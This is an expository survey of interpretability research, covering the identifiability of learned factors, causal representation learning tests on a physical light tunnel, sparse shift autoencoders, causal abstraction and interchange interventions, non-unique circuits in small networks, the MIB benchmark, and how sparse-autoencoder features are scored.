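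A rotation can produce a different set of factors that fits the same data. Suppose the two original factors are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. We can convert each to a standard normal score, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back. The point (0.84, 0.5) has normal scores of about (1, 0), which rotate to (0.71, 0.71) and convert back to (0.76, 0.76). The new factors are also independent and uniform, but each blends both original factors. A method that found the original factors would be completely entangled with respect to the blended ones, even though the data are the same in both cases. Locatello and colleagues note that success in practice is still possible, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. The method's assumptions have to match that structure.

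### How an intervention breaks the tie

Return to the two normal factors and suppose that someone intervenes on z₁, raising its variance from 1 to 4. In the correct coordinates, one variance changes and the covariance stays at 0. In the coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, both variances move to (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and the covariance becomes (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. For a rotation by any angle θ,

Var(u) = 1 + 3cos²θ, Var(v) = 1 + 3sin²θ, Cov(u, v) = 1.5 sin 2θ

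The covariance is zero only when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees. These rotations only swap the factors or change their signs, so the axes are now fixed up to permutation and sign.

The new data identify the real factors only under the assumption that the intervention acted on a single factor. Without that assumption, u and v could be the real factors, and the intervention could have changed both and made them correlated. If the intervention did act on several factors, the method may select the wrong axes with high confidence.

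With more than two factors, intervening on one is not enough. If there are three, raising the variance of z₁ leaves z₂ and z₃ free to rotate between themselves until one of them is also intervened on. A single change of conditions can identify all the factors if it gives each a different variance and keeps them independent. For example, if the variances go from 1, 1 and 1 to 2, 3 and 5, the coordinates along any other set of axes become correlated.

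### Labels, time and restricted decoders

This last idea extends to nonlinear mixing. Hyvärinen and colleagues consider data in known segments, such as stretches of a recording, with factors that follow a different distribution in each segment. Suppose that the log-density of factor i in segment τ is bᵢ(zᵢ) + λ_τᵢ qᵢ(zᵢ), where only the number λ_τᵢ varies between segments. The log-density of an observation is the sum of these terms plus a term for how the mixing stretches space. The mixing never changes, so subtracting the log-density in segment 0 removes the stretching term and leaves

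Σᵢ (λ_τᵢ − λ₀ᵢ) qᵢ(zᵢ)

Any other model that fits the data must give the same sum in every segment. If there are more segments than factors, and the segments vary enough, its q's must be a linear mixture of the true ones, which linear ICA can undo. The result may be weaker than any of the standard classes suggests. For instance, if only the variances change, q is the square, so one recovers zᵢ² and can't distinguish −3 from 3. Instead of the segment number, one can use any recorded label that the factors' distributions depend on, such as the subject in a medical study or the country in an international one.

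Data recorded over time can help identify the factors even when conditions stay the same. If two factors evolve independently, the present value of one is independent of the other's past at every delay. For the coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the covariance between u now and v some steps earlier is (ρ₁ − ρ₂)/2, where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the factors' correlations with their own values that many steps earlier. This covariance reveals the rotation if one factor persists longer than the other. If both persist equally, normal factors remain ambiguous, but later theorems show that factors sufficiently far from normal can be recovered up to a monotonic change in each.

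Other theorems restrict the decoder and make no assumption about how the factors are distributed. In the simplest case that Matthes and colleagues study, each factor affects a separate set of pixels, and no factor can be split into parts that affect separate pixels. A learned decoder whose factors also affect separate sets of pixels must then recover the true factors, each up to an invertible transformation. They also prove a version in which the sets may overlap, as when one object casts a shadow on another, if neither set contains the other and some further sparsity conditions hold. The simple version can separate two objects in a picture, but not one object's colour from its position, since both affect the same pixels.

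Restrictions on the mixing function can also be too strong. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that a mixing function that locally preserves all lengths and angles must be affine, so an identifiability theorem that assumes this property would not cover any nonlinear mixing.

### What causal representation learning adds

Researchers in causal representation learning (CRL) allow factors to cause one another, so they can't rely on the factors being independent. Besides the factors, they want a graph of which factor causes which, and variables that respond to interventions as the graph predicts.

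Whether interventions can identify a causal variable depends partly on their kind. A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, while a soft one changes how the variable behaves but leaves its causes in place. Suppose rainfall r raises the level of a river, w = r + e, where e is independent noise. Consider a false variable w′ = w + ar, the river level plus some multiple a of the rainfall. Then w′ = (1 + a)r + e, which also looks like an effect of rainfall with the same noise. A soft intervention that changes only e affects w and w′ in the same way, so we can't tell from it which one is real. A dam that sets the river level regardless of rain is a perfect intervention. It makes w independent of rainfall, but w′ still contains ar and remains correlated with rainfall unless a = 0.

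This agrees with the general results for linear mixing that *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) reviews. One perfect intervention per variable is enough to recover the variables and the graph. One soft intervention per variable recovers each variable only up to a linear combination with its ancestors, the variables upstream of it. It also shows which variables are upstream of which, but not which effects are direct. For example, if rain raises rivers and rivers flood cellars, these interventions wouldn't show whether rain also floods cellars directly.

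Identifying causal variables can require data that is hard to obtain. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) notes that for linear causal models with linear mixing, one perfect intervention per variable is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) describes a theorem that requires at least two per variable. Natural variation between environments can sometimes replace deliberate interventions, but *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) reviews a recent theorem of this kind that requires a reference condition in which the causal influences vanish. In the river example, that would mean having data from a place where rain has no effect on the water level.

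Even recovering all the causal variables may not be enough to predict the effects of interventions. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) constructs a case that meets the conditions of an existing theorem, so the variables are identifiable up to permutation and scaling, but the resulting causal model still predicts these effects incorrectly. Correct predictions need additional assumptions about which actions in the world count as interventions on which variables.

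### Sparse shift autoencoders

The best-developed transfer of these ideas to language models uses paired texts. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, start from the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a model's activation vector x is a linear function of the concepts c in the text:

x = Ac

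A model may have far more concepts than activations, in which case the map A from concepts to activations can't be inverted. The method therefore uses the difference between the vectors for two texts, x̃ − x = A(c̃ − c). Concepts that are the same in both texts cancel out, leaving only those that vary within pairs, and there may be few enough of these to recover. For example, changing "pretty pink round matte frame" to "ugly grey round metallic frame" changes three concepts but keeps the shape and the object the same.

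A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) works like an SAE but encodes and rebuilds these differences instead of the activations. It also limits how many coordinates are active on average. In practice, the limit applies to the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, which is easier to optimise. Joshi and colleagues prove that accurate rebuilding alone recovers the concept changes up to an invertible linear mixing. With the right limit on active coordinates and enough variety in the pairs, they are recovered up to permutation and scaling.

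Suppose, for example, that a third of the pairs differ only in sentiment, a third only in tense, and a third in both, by random amounts s and t. The correct coordinates (s, t) have 1, 1 and 2 active entries in the three cases, an average of 1.33. The mixed coordinates (s + t, s − t) always have 2. Any mixing raises the average, so the limit excludes it.

Now suppose that sentiment and topic always change together, by separate random amounts. The correct coordinates always have 2 active entries, but so do the mixed ones, so sparsity can't distinguish them. An SSAE can find the plane that contains both concepts, but not the two directions within it. If the two changes are instead always in the same proportion, all the differences lie along one line, and a single coordinate can account for both concepts.

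The theorem therefore requires that for any two varying concepts, some pairs change the first without the second and others change the second without the first. The requirement fails if tense (t) changes only when sentiment (s) does, even if sentiment sometimes changes alone, because the coordinates (s + t, t) then have as few active entries as (s, t). The requirement allows concepts to correlate, and it can hold even if every pair changes all but one of the varying concepts.

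Joshi and colleagues tested SSAEs on the last layer of Gemma-2-2B. The table gives MCC scores for SSAEs, for GemmaScope (a set of SAEs trained on a large body of text), and for linear probes trained with labels.

| Data | SSAE | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that change language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Questions about common misconceptions | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
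| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The theory predicts the large advantage on correlated concepts. Correlation can inflate MCC, but this would have helped the ordinary SAEs too, and three kinds of ordinary SAE that Joshi and colleagues trained themselves scored only 0.50 to 0.55. The advantage is mostly smaller on realistic text. For refusal it is 0.01, well within the SSAE's variation of 0.04 between runs, and the SSAE's score on biographies varied by 0.21. The probes' high scores show that these concepts are linearly readable, so the SSAE probably scores lower because the real pairs do not meet the theorem's conditions or because training does not find the best solution.

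The experiments also don't match the theorem, which assumes exactly as many coordinates as varying concepts. Nobody knows that number for real text, so Joshi and colleagues used as many coordinates as the layer has activations. They found that exceeding the correct number lowers MCC substantially, even though steering becomes more accurate. They don't claim that SSAEs are better than SAEs in general. They object that sparsity in ordinary SAEs doesn't guarantee a unique code, because classical proofs of uniqueness require the feature directions to be nearly uncorrelated. That may not hold for concepts as closely related as truthfulness and harmlessness.

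### Three methods in a light tunnel

Most causal representation learning (CRL) methods have passed tests only on synthetic data that their inventors generated to fit the methods' assumptions. *CausalVerse* (2025) is a more demanding benchmark of realistic simulated images and videos whose causal variables are known. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, went further by testing CRL methods on a physical device.

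Gamella and colleagues' light tunnel has a lamp with adjustable red, green and blue brightness, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and several light sensors. The true factors are the three brightness settings and the two filter angles. The filters dim the light by an amount that depends on the angle between them, while reflections at the edge of the picture reveal the angle of each filter. This process is much simpler than a rendered scene, and a small neural network can imitate the pictures well. Gamella and colleagues compared the real data with data from such a noiseless simulator.

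The first method, contrastive CRL, learns from interventions on single factors, here using 60,000 images, 10,000 from each of six conditions. Its MCC was 0.89 on simulated images but 0.29 on real ones. The number of corrections needed in its causal graph rose from 2.0 to 7.6, and five runs on the real images gave very different graphs. Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to noise, because the method assumes that the same settings always produce the same image, whereas the real lamp flickers and the camera adds noise. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require a simulator with realistic noise.

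CITRIS, a method for sequences in which the interventions are known at every step, failed on both real and simulated data. Ideally, each learned variable would predict its own factor with an R² of 1 and every other factor with an R² of 0. The average R² for the matching factor was 0.09 on the real data and 0.12 on the simulated data, while the highest R² for a wrong factor was about 0.6 on both.

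The multiview method looks for factors that two sets of measurements share. It recovered the lamp's colours from the camera and the light sensors, although the sensors sometimes give similar readings for different colours, which violates an assumption of the theory. But it couldn't recover the filter angles from the camera and the angle sensors, even though those sensors measure the angles almost directly. A network with the same architecture learned to predict the angles from the pictures when it was trained with labels, which shows that the pictures contain the necessary information.

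These results don't refute the theorems, whose proofs assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation. For CITRIS and the multiview method, Gamella and colleagues can't rule out that the choice of architecture or the amount of data caused the poor results, though they searched widely for good training settings, repeated experiments from the original papers and consulted some of the methods' inventors. They also chose the factors' causal structure themselves, so the tunnel experiments test only the assumptions about mixing, and success there wouldn't guarantee success elsewhere. Still, the methods' difficulty with just five known factors is a concern for anyone who hopes to apply them to a language model.

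### Models without a true list of concepts

One can object that a method has nothing to recover from a language model, because nobody designed it around a list of concepts the way somebody designed the tunnel with five settings. Even the resistor circuit has several valid descriptions, and language surely has many more.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi and colleagues argue that the causal variables a study can recover depend on the variations it can observe. Someone who can only look at two iron filings, weigh them and pick them up can't tell that one is magnetised and the other isn't, but someone with a magnet can. Similarly, testing whether a model treats sentiment separately from topic requires cases in which one changes and the other doesn't. A study therefore identifies a set of explanations that fit the interactions tried so far, and new interactions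 can narrow that set.

This reply seems right, and one can state it without mentioning true concepts. If the differences between a model's activations are sparse combinations of certain directions, and those combinations vary enough, then no other set of directions describes the differences as sparsely. Researchers can partly check this claim about the activations by measuring the reconstruction error. However, the directions depend on which pairs of inputs are compared. Pairs of film reviews and pairs of legal contracts may yield different directions from the same model, and neither set is uniquely correct. Unlike someone who studies the weather, researchers can write the missing pairs themselves, for example by changing a review's sentiment while keeping its topic.

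A correct description of the world may not describe a network trained on data from it. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) cites models that predicted the orbits of planets accurately but, when probed, turned out not to have learned Newtonian mechanics. A method that recovered the true forces from the orbits would therefore have described these models wrongly. SSAEs avoid part of this problem because they are trained on the model's own activations, but the model may still not use a direction that an SSAE has uniquely identified.

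## Faithfulness to the network's computation

A network may not use a direction to compute its answer, even if the data identify that direction uniquely. To claim that it does, a researcher needs an account of the computation and a way to compare that account with the network. The most developed way is causal abstraction. A simpler algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables can be matched with parts of the network's activations so that intervening on a variable and intervening on the matched activations give corresponding results.

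Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, write this as an equation. Let τ translate a complete state of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and let ω translate an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. Then for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

Researchers have applied the same theory to weather patterns, brains and batteries, but they can test it much more strictly on a neural network, where they can set any activation exactly.

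### One interchange intervention

Suppose a network adds three numbers x, y and z, and a researcher suspects that it first computes s = x + y and then s + z. She believes that certain activations in one layer hold s.

She picks a base input, (1, 2, 4), whose answer is 7, and a source input, (5, 3, 6), whose s is 8. In the algorithm, she replaces the base's s with 8, which gives 8 + 4 = 12. In the network, she runs both inputs, copies the activations said to hold s from the source run into the base run, and lets the later layers compute the output. An output of 12 matches the algorithm. If the output is still 7, the copied activations had no effect. If it is 14, they contained the source's whole sum.

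This procedure is an interchange intervention. She repeats it for many pairs of inputs and counts the matches:

interchange intervention accuracy = matches / interventions tested

When a researcher copies activations from one run of a network into another, some input does produce each copied value, but the combination of those values with the second run's other activations may be new.

The result depends on which part of the layer she copies. Suppose the layer has two activations, (s + z, s − z), and the output is the first. The base gives (7, −1) and the source gives (14, 2). Copying the first activation gives 14, and copying the second leaves 7, so neither neuron holds s. But half the sum of the activations is s, and half their difference is z. If she changes the half-sum to 8 and keeps the half-difference at 4, the activations become (12, 4) and the output is 12.

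The test can also reject an algorithm, such as one that adds y and z first. If the network used that algorithm, the same pair of inputs should give 1 + 9 = 10. But this layer has already combined x and y, so no part of it holds y + z, and the algorithm would score badly.

### Learning where a variable is

In a layer with thousands of activations, nobody can find the right combination by inspection. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. The researcher chooses the number of dimensions k that the variable may occupy and starts with some rotation W of the layer's axes. For each pair of inputs, she rotates both activation vectors, swaps the first k coordinates, and rotates back:

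h′ = W⁻¹(first k coordinates of W·h_source, other coordinates of W·h_base)

She runs the rest of the network from h′ and compares its output with the algorithm's prediction. Training then adjusts W to reduce the mismatch, without changing the network's own weights. Finally, she measures interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that she did not use for training.

The standard test case is a puzzle called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm uses one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does, then compares them. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, and so 6,561 combinations of base and source for either variable. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to follow this algorithm and used a program to check that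 it passes every test. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, however, no grouping of neurons matched the algorithm in a network trained on the puzzle, but a rotation of the network's activations did.

### Maps that can fit anything

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction says that the map has to be a rotation, and networks may store some information nonlinearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network, at least for interchange interventions, under five assumptions:

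- The possible inputs are countable, as texts of finite length are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's variables fit into the network in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The map can work like an enormous lookup table. Each input produces distinct activations, so the map can use them to identify the input and look up the value that the algorithm's variable should have. After the swap, the inverse map turns the new coordinates back into activations. Some activation vector produces the output that the algorithm predicts, so the inverse map can send the new coordinates to that vector. The output can therefore match the prediction because the map carries out the algorithm, even if the network does not.

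Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. On hierarchical equality, rotations gave much lower accuracy in the network's third layer than in earlier ones. This difference vanished with nonlinear maps, so it may not show where the network stores its variables. Accuracy was above 80% even for a network with random weights.

They then studied Pythia language models on indirect object identification, the task of continuing sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave the keys to" with the correct name, "Anna". The proposed algorithm has a single variable for the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained Pythia models. For the model with 410 million parameters, which began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, the most complex map had almost perfect accuracy throughout training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model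 learned the task.

An untrained model does not solve the task, so this result goes beyond the theorem. When the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, whichever map is used, and the network gives its ordinary answer even if that answer is wrong. Randomly chosen pairs seldom include this case, so it helps to report a network's accuracy without interventions next to its interchange accuracy. Comparing the two can identify a network that can't do the task, but not one that does the task in some other way.

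The learned maps also had low accuracy when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the training sentences. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names, much as an expressive probe can memorise words. In another experiment, none of the maps did better than about 50% with an algorithm that only copies the first object and compares everything later. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps. The theorem therefore guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that training will find it.

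### What would justify a limit

An obvious reply is that researchers must restrict the maps. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued earlier that, on a loose enough account of running a program, it is trivial for a physical system to run one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* treats the new theorem as a stronger version of their argument.

It also gives an example in which a fairly simple map causes trouble. A circuit for hierarchical equality has two internal variables: d₁ records whether the first pair matches, and d₂ is already the final answer, which the output copies. The second pair matches exactly when d₁ and d₂ are equal, so a map can recover that value from them. Under this map, the circuit counts as an implementation of the step-by-step algorithm, although it has no separate step for the second pair.

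*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts even an odd translation as enough for explaining one fixed set of inputs and outputs, because it shows how to manipulate the system in terms people understand. But people usually want to know what a network will do with inputs that nobody has tried. For example, a child who compares shapes and faces by the step-by-step algorithm should also be able to compare arrows. An explanation will predict this only if it describes variables that the system also uses for new cases, and the paper suggests that this may justify a preference for linear maps. It cites experiments in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict a language model's behaviour on altered tasks, such as judging whether a price lies in a given range when the currency changes.

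Another argument for linearity is that a layer usually begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so it can easily use linearly stored information. According to the same paper, there was also no known case, as of 2025, of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly, though this evidence is limited because most studies had searched only with linear maps. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store causal variables nonlinearly, encoding a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the sequence in the vector's length.

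Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when researchers have reason to think the relevant features are linear. Without such a reason, they see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. They lean towards linearity because of the close fit between linear maps and Pythia's progress, but say they can't turn this intuition into an argument. Prediction on new kinds of input seems a better criterion. It requires no assumption about how networks store information, and it already counts against the nonlinear maps that failed on unfamiliar names.

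### Linear maps can mislead too

Suppose a network stores three numbers as (x, y, z) and adds them all in one last step. A researcher looking for x + y can shift the first two activations equally until their sum is 8, and if z is 4, the output becomes 12, as predicted. Another researcher looking for y + z can do the same with the last two activations. Both score 100% using only a rotation. This is fairly harmless, since addition gives the same result in any order.

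*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse case. Suppose a layer has one activation, g, for the gender of a sentence's subject (−1 for "man", 1 for "woman") and another, n, that determines the verb (negative for "is", positive for "are"). Nothing later in the network uses g. Since "man" and "woman" are both singular, (g, n) is (−1, −1) for "man" and (1, −1) for "woman".

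The layer can also be described with the coordinates g and n − g, which is a valid linear map. For "man" these are −1 and 0. Copying only the first coordinate from "woman" and keeping the second at 0 changes the activations to (1, 1), and the network writes "the man are". The verb changes because holding n − g fixed while changing g forces n to change too, but the result makes it look as though gender controls the verb.

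A parasite feature joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. An invertible linear map that does this provably exists whenever both directions exist and the inputs are sufficiently well separated. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough. In Pythia-1B, one such map made a subject's gender change the number of the verb.

The other case is more worrying because researchers had proposed the algorithm, whereas nobody would seriously propose the previous one. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens. If Llama 3.1 8B has a variable for this carry, then copying its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to locate such a variable. A slightly more flexible linear map succeeded, but it relied on one direction that separates sums with and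 without a carry and another that raises or lowers the answer by ten.

When the researchers deleted both directions, Llama got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Deleting two random directions left accuracy at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that Llama does not use the two directions to add, but not proof, because the small loss could mean that they contribute slightly, and a network can compensate for deleted parts. A second check supports the same verdict. In genuine subject–verb agreement, sentences already lie in the region of the map that produces their verb form. In the parasitic cases, all the original inputs lie in a neutral region, and only the intervention moves them out of it. The verdict is still somewhat vague because it depends on the two directions being causally unrelated, which the paper describes as hard to define for a neural network.

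### Two inputs that always agree

A causal abstraction can mislead even without a learned map. The 2026 forum post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model with two inputs, X₁ and X₂. An internal variable X₃ copies X₁, and the output X₅ copies X₃, so X₂ has no effect on the output. The example uses only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The proposed explanation is a chain, Y₁ → Y₂ → Y₃, in which each variable copies the one before. Y₁ corresponds to X₂, Y₂ to X₃ and Y₃ to X₅. Without interventions, the chain and the model agree on both inputs. When the input is (0, 0), setting X₃ to 1 in the model gives an output of 1, and so does setting Y₂ to 1 in the chain. Every such test succeeds, so the chain is a valid abstraction, even though it attributes the output to the wrong input variable. For the new input (1, 0), the chain predicts 0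 but the model returns 1.

One commenter replied that causal models always need assumptions about their inputs, and another said the explanation should state the condition X₁ = X₂. The post's author agrees that this condition would make the predictions correct but says the explanation would still not be a good one, because the chain describes the mechanism incorrectly on the two original inputs.

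This argument seems right, though the puzzle is a bigger problem for the definition than for practice. Anyone with access to the model can run it on (1, 0). With a language model, the hard part is noticing that two properties always agree in the test data, as the grammatical numbers of the two nouns did in "the boy with the key", and then writing inputs in which they differ. A researcher can't tell from an accuracy of 100% that such inputs are needed.

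### Many circuits in one small network

The methods described so far start with an algorithm and then search for its location in the network. Researchers can also start with a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then interpret the circuit's components. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether either strategy leads to a single answer in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025).

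Researchers trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

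Starting from algorithms also did not show which one the network used. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both algorithms had perfect interchange intervention accuracy in the same network, with a combined 159 different placements.

| Strategy | Median number of explanations, 2 neurons per hidden layer | 5 neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
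| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The numbers of placements and circuits fell when a network had to compute several functions at once, though only up to four. To check a larger case, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

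Some of this variety must be trivial. A circuit that works may well still work with an idle connection added, and the two versions are counted separately. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, apart from a little noise the researchers added, so there are few chances to rule out rival explanations. A language model has vastly more inputs but also vastly more components, and Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

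*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out another weakness of circuits, which is that causal dependence in a network is not necessarily transitive. Suppose a component a changes b from 2 to 3, and c responds only to whether b is above 1. Then a affects b, and b can affect c, but a has no effect on c. A diagram made of individually tested connections may therefore show a path from one component to another that it doesn't affect.

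### Unique or merely useful

Whether it matters that several explanations can fit the same network depends partly on what an explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position under which an explanation must predict the network's behaviour and let people manipulate it, and several explanations may do so equally well. Similarly, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but give the same predictions.

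The two versions of mechanics give the same predictions for every experiment, but two circuits that rely on different neurons may give different predictions about what happens when someone disables one of those neurons in the full network. The search for circuits did not test this because it only ran each circuit by itself. Even if both circuits are sufficient for the behaviour, at most one of them can be the mechanism the network uses.

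It therefore seems reasonable to accept more than one explanation, but not every explanation that works on the inputs at hand. Explanations that differ only in their labels or level of detail can coexist. If two explanations predict different results for some input or intervention, a researcher can usually run that case to test them. She should report the set of explanations that survive her tests, much as an identifiability theorem states its result up to certain changes. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) works towards a theory of this for causal abstraction by examining which changes to a representation are guaranteed to preserve an existing abstraction. Simplicity is a poor substitute for testing explanations. In the XOR networks, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and it would be odd to reject an explanation because it contains one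 more neuron than another.

### Comparing networks without explaining them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks work in the same way, without choosing an explanation of how either works. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Their method makes variants of each network by altering components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the mechanism alone. It then compares activations, using a distance that ignores linear transformations. In each of n rounds, a network earns a point if its activations are at least as close to those of its own variant as to those of the other network. With s points in total for both networks,

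congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the networks are indistinguishable, each gets a point about half the time, so s/n and congruity are both near 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on 600 networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They derived the networks from six hand-coded programs, so they knew how each one worked. Networks with the same program had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between networks that sort the list using different programs, and 0.01 between networks that sort and networks that count. On the task of choosing the right name, congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier studies of their circuits. If a model with 2.8 billion parameters works like one with 160 million,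 researchers could study the smaller one.

The approach has some of the difficulties it was meant to avoid. Someone has to find a circuit before making the variants, and a network may have many circuits. The distance is linear, so the method again assumes something about how networks store information. If the maps were unrestricted, the definition would be useless, because all algorithms for a task would have the same implementations. The scores are also hard to compare across tasks. GPT-2's next-word prediction had a congruity of 0.48 with its part-of-speech identification, higher than the congruity between two different ways of sorting a list.

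### A common benchmark

Researchers used to test each new method on their own tasks with their own scores. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to make methods comparable. The benchmark has four main tasks (choosing the right name, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions) and four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. One track scores methods for finding circuits, and the other scores methods for locating an algorithm's variables in a model.

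For circuits, let m be how strongly a model prefers the correct answer to the answer for an altered input. The faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where ∅ is the network with every component disabled. A value of 1 means that the circuit's preference is as strong as the whole network's. The benchmark computes f for circuits of many sizes and derives two scores. One is the area under the curve, which rewards circuits that do the task well. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which rewards circuits that behave like the network.

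A circuit can perform a task well without matching the network's behavior, because it may leave out components that work against the right answer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition based on the benchmark. The best circuits for choosing names in Gemma-2-2B scored 3.20 for performance, which means they preferred the right name about three times as strongly as Gemma does and are therefore poor descriptions of Gemma.

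The best methods found circuits that matched the network's behaviour much more closely than random circuits did. On the same task, their distance from the network's behaviour was 0.01 to 0.03, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. The methods did worse on the harder science questions, where the best distance for Llama was 0.18.

The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit, so that researchers can check whether methods find the right connections. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best method in Arad and colleagues' comparison scored 0.81. How closely a method's circuits matched GPT-2's behaviour was an unreliable guide to how well it found the known connections. One method scored 0.78 for finding them, but its circuits for GPT-2 were 0.29 away from the model's behaviour. Another came within 0.03 on GPT-2 but scored only 0.71 on the known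 circuit. A single model with a known circuit can't establish much, but these results are what we would expect if many different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour.

On the other track, DAS did best at locating variables, and the features of sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. DAS has an advantage because it trains on the same kind of intervention that the benchmark scores. In the competition, one team improved on the earlier results with low-dimensional and nonlinear maps. Given the theorem on unrestricted maps, these maps may have supplied the variables rather than found them. As a safeguard, the benchmark's private test set for the task of choosing names uses names and objects that don't occur in the public data. Such a test might not catch a parasite feature, which can work on new sums as well as old ones. The carry in two-digit addition is one of the benchmark's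 proposed variables, so anyone who locates it should also have to show that Llama adds worse without it.

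## Readable components: sparse dictionaries and neurons

Distributed alignment search can only locate a variable that a researcher has already proposed. To find out what else a layer contains, researchers divide its activations into many components and try to describe what each one responds to. A component is readable if a person or a model can describe what it responds to and the description predicts its activity on new inputs. Testing on new inputs matters because people can invent an explanation for almost any handful of examples.

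Suppose one component of a language model is active only on the word "Tuesday". It is readable, but if changing it makes no difference to later layers, an account of the model's answers that relies on it is unfaithful. And if the factor behind the texts is the day of the week, the component captures only one of seven values. Conversely, a component that is essential to the model's computation may have no short description.

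### How researchers score a description

Language models usually do both the describing and the judging. The researcher first collects passages on which the component is most active, and one model reads them and writes a short description. A second model sees only this description and some new passages, and estimates the component's activity âₜ at each word t. The score is the correlation between the estimates and the real activity aₜ:

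score = Corr(âₜ, aₜ)

This test is called simulation. In an easier test, called detection, the second model only has to pick out the passages where the component is active.

OpenAI tried simulation on a large scale in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2. According to the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the descriptions accounted for more than half of the variance in activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

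Detection scores depend heavily on which passages the judge has to reject. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 95% for neurons in a recent language model, but the passages to reject were random text. If a neuron responds only to goalkeepers in ice hockey, the description "sport" will do well against random text and badly against reports of football matches. Even a high accuracy can leave many false alarms when a component is rarely active. If a judge misclassifies 5% of both activating and non-activating passages, and only one passage in 1,000 activates the neuron, the judge will wrongly flag about 50 of them.

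### What the training objective rewards

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most common source of components to describe. For an activation vector x, an SAE computes a list of features z and a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c) and x̂ = W_dec z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vectors b and c. The objective is to minimise

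L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

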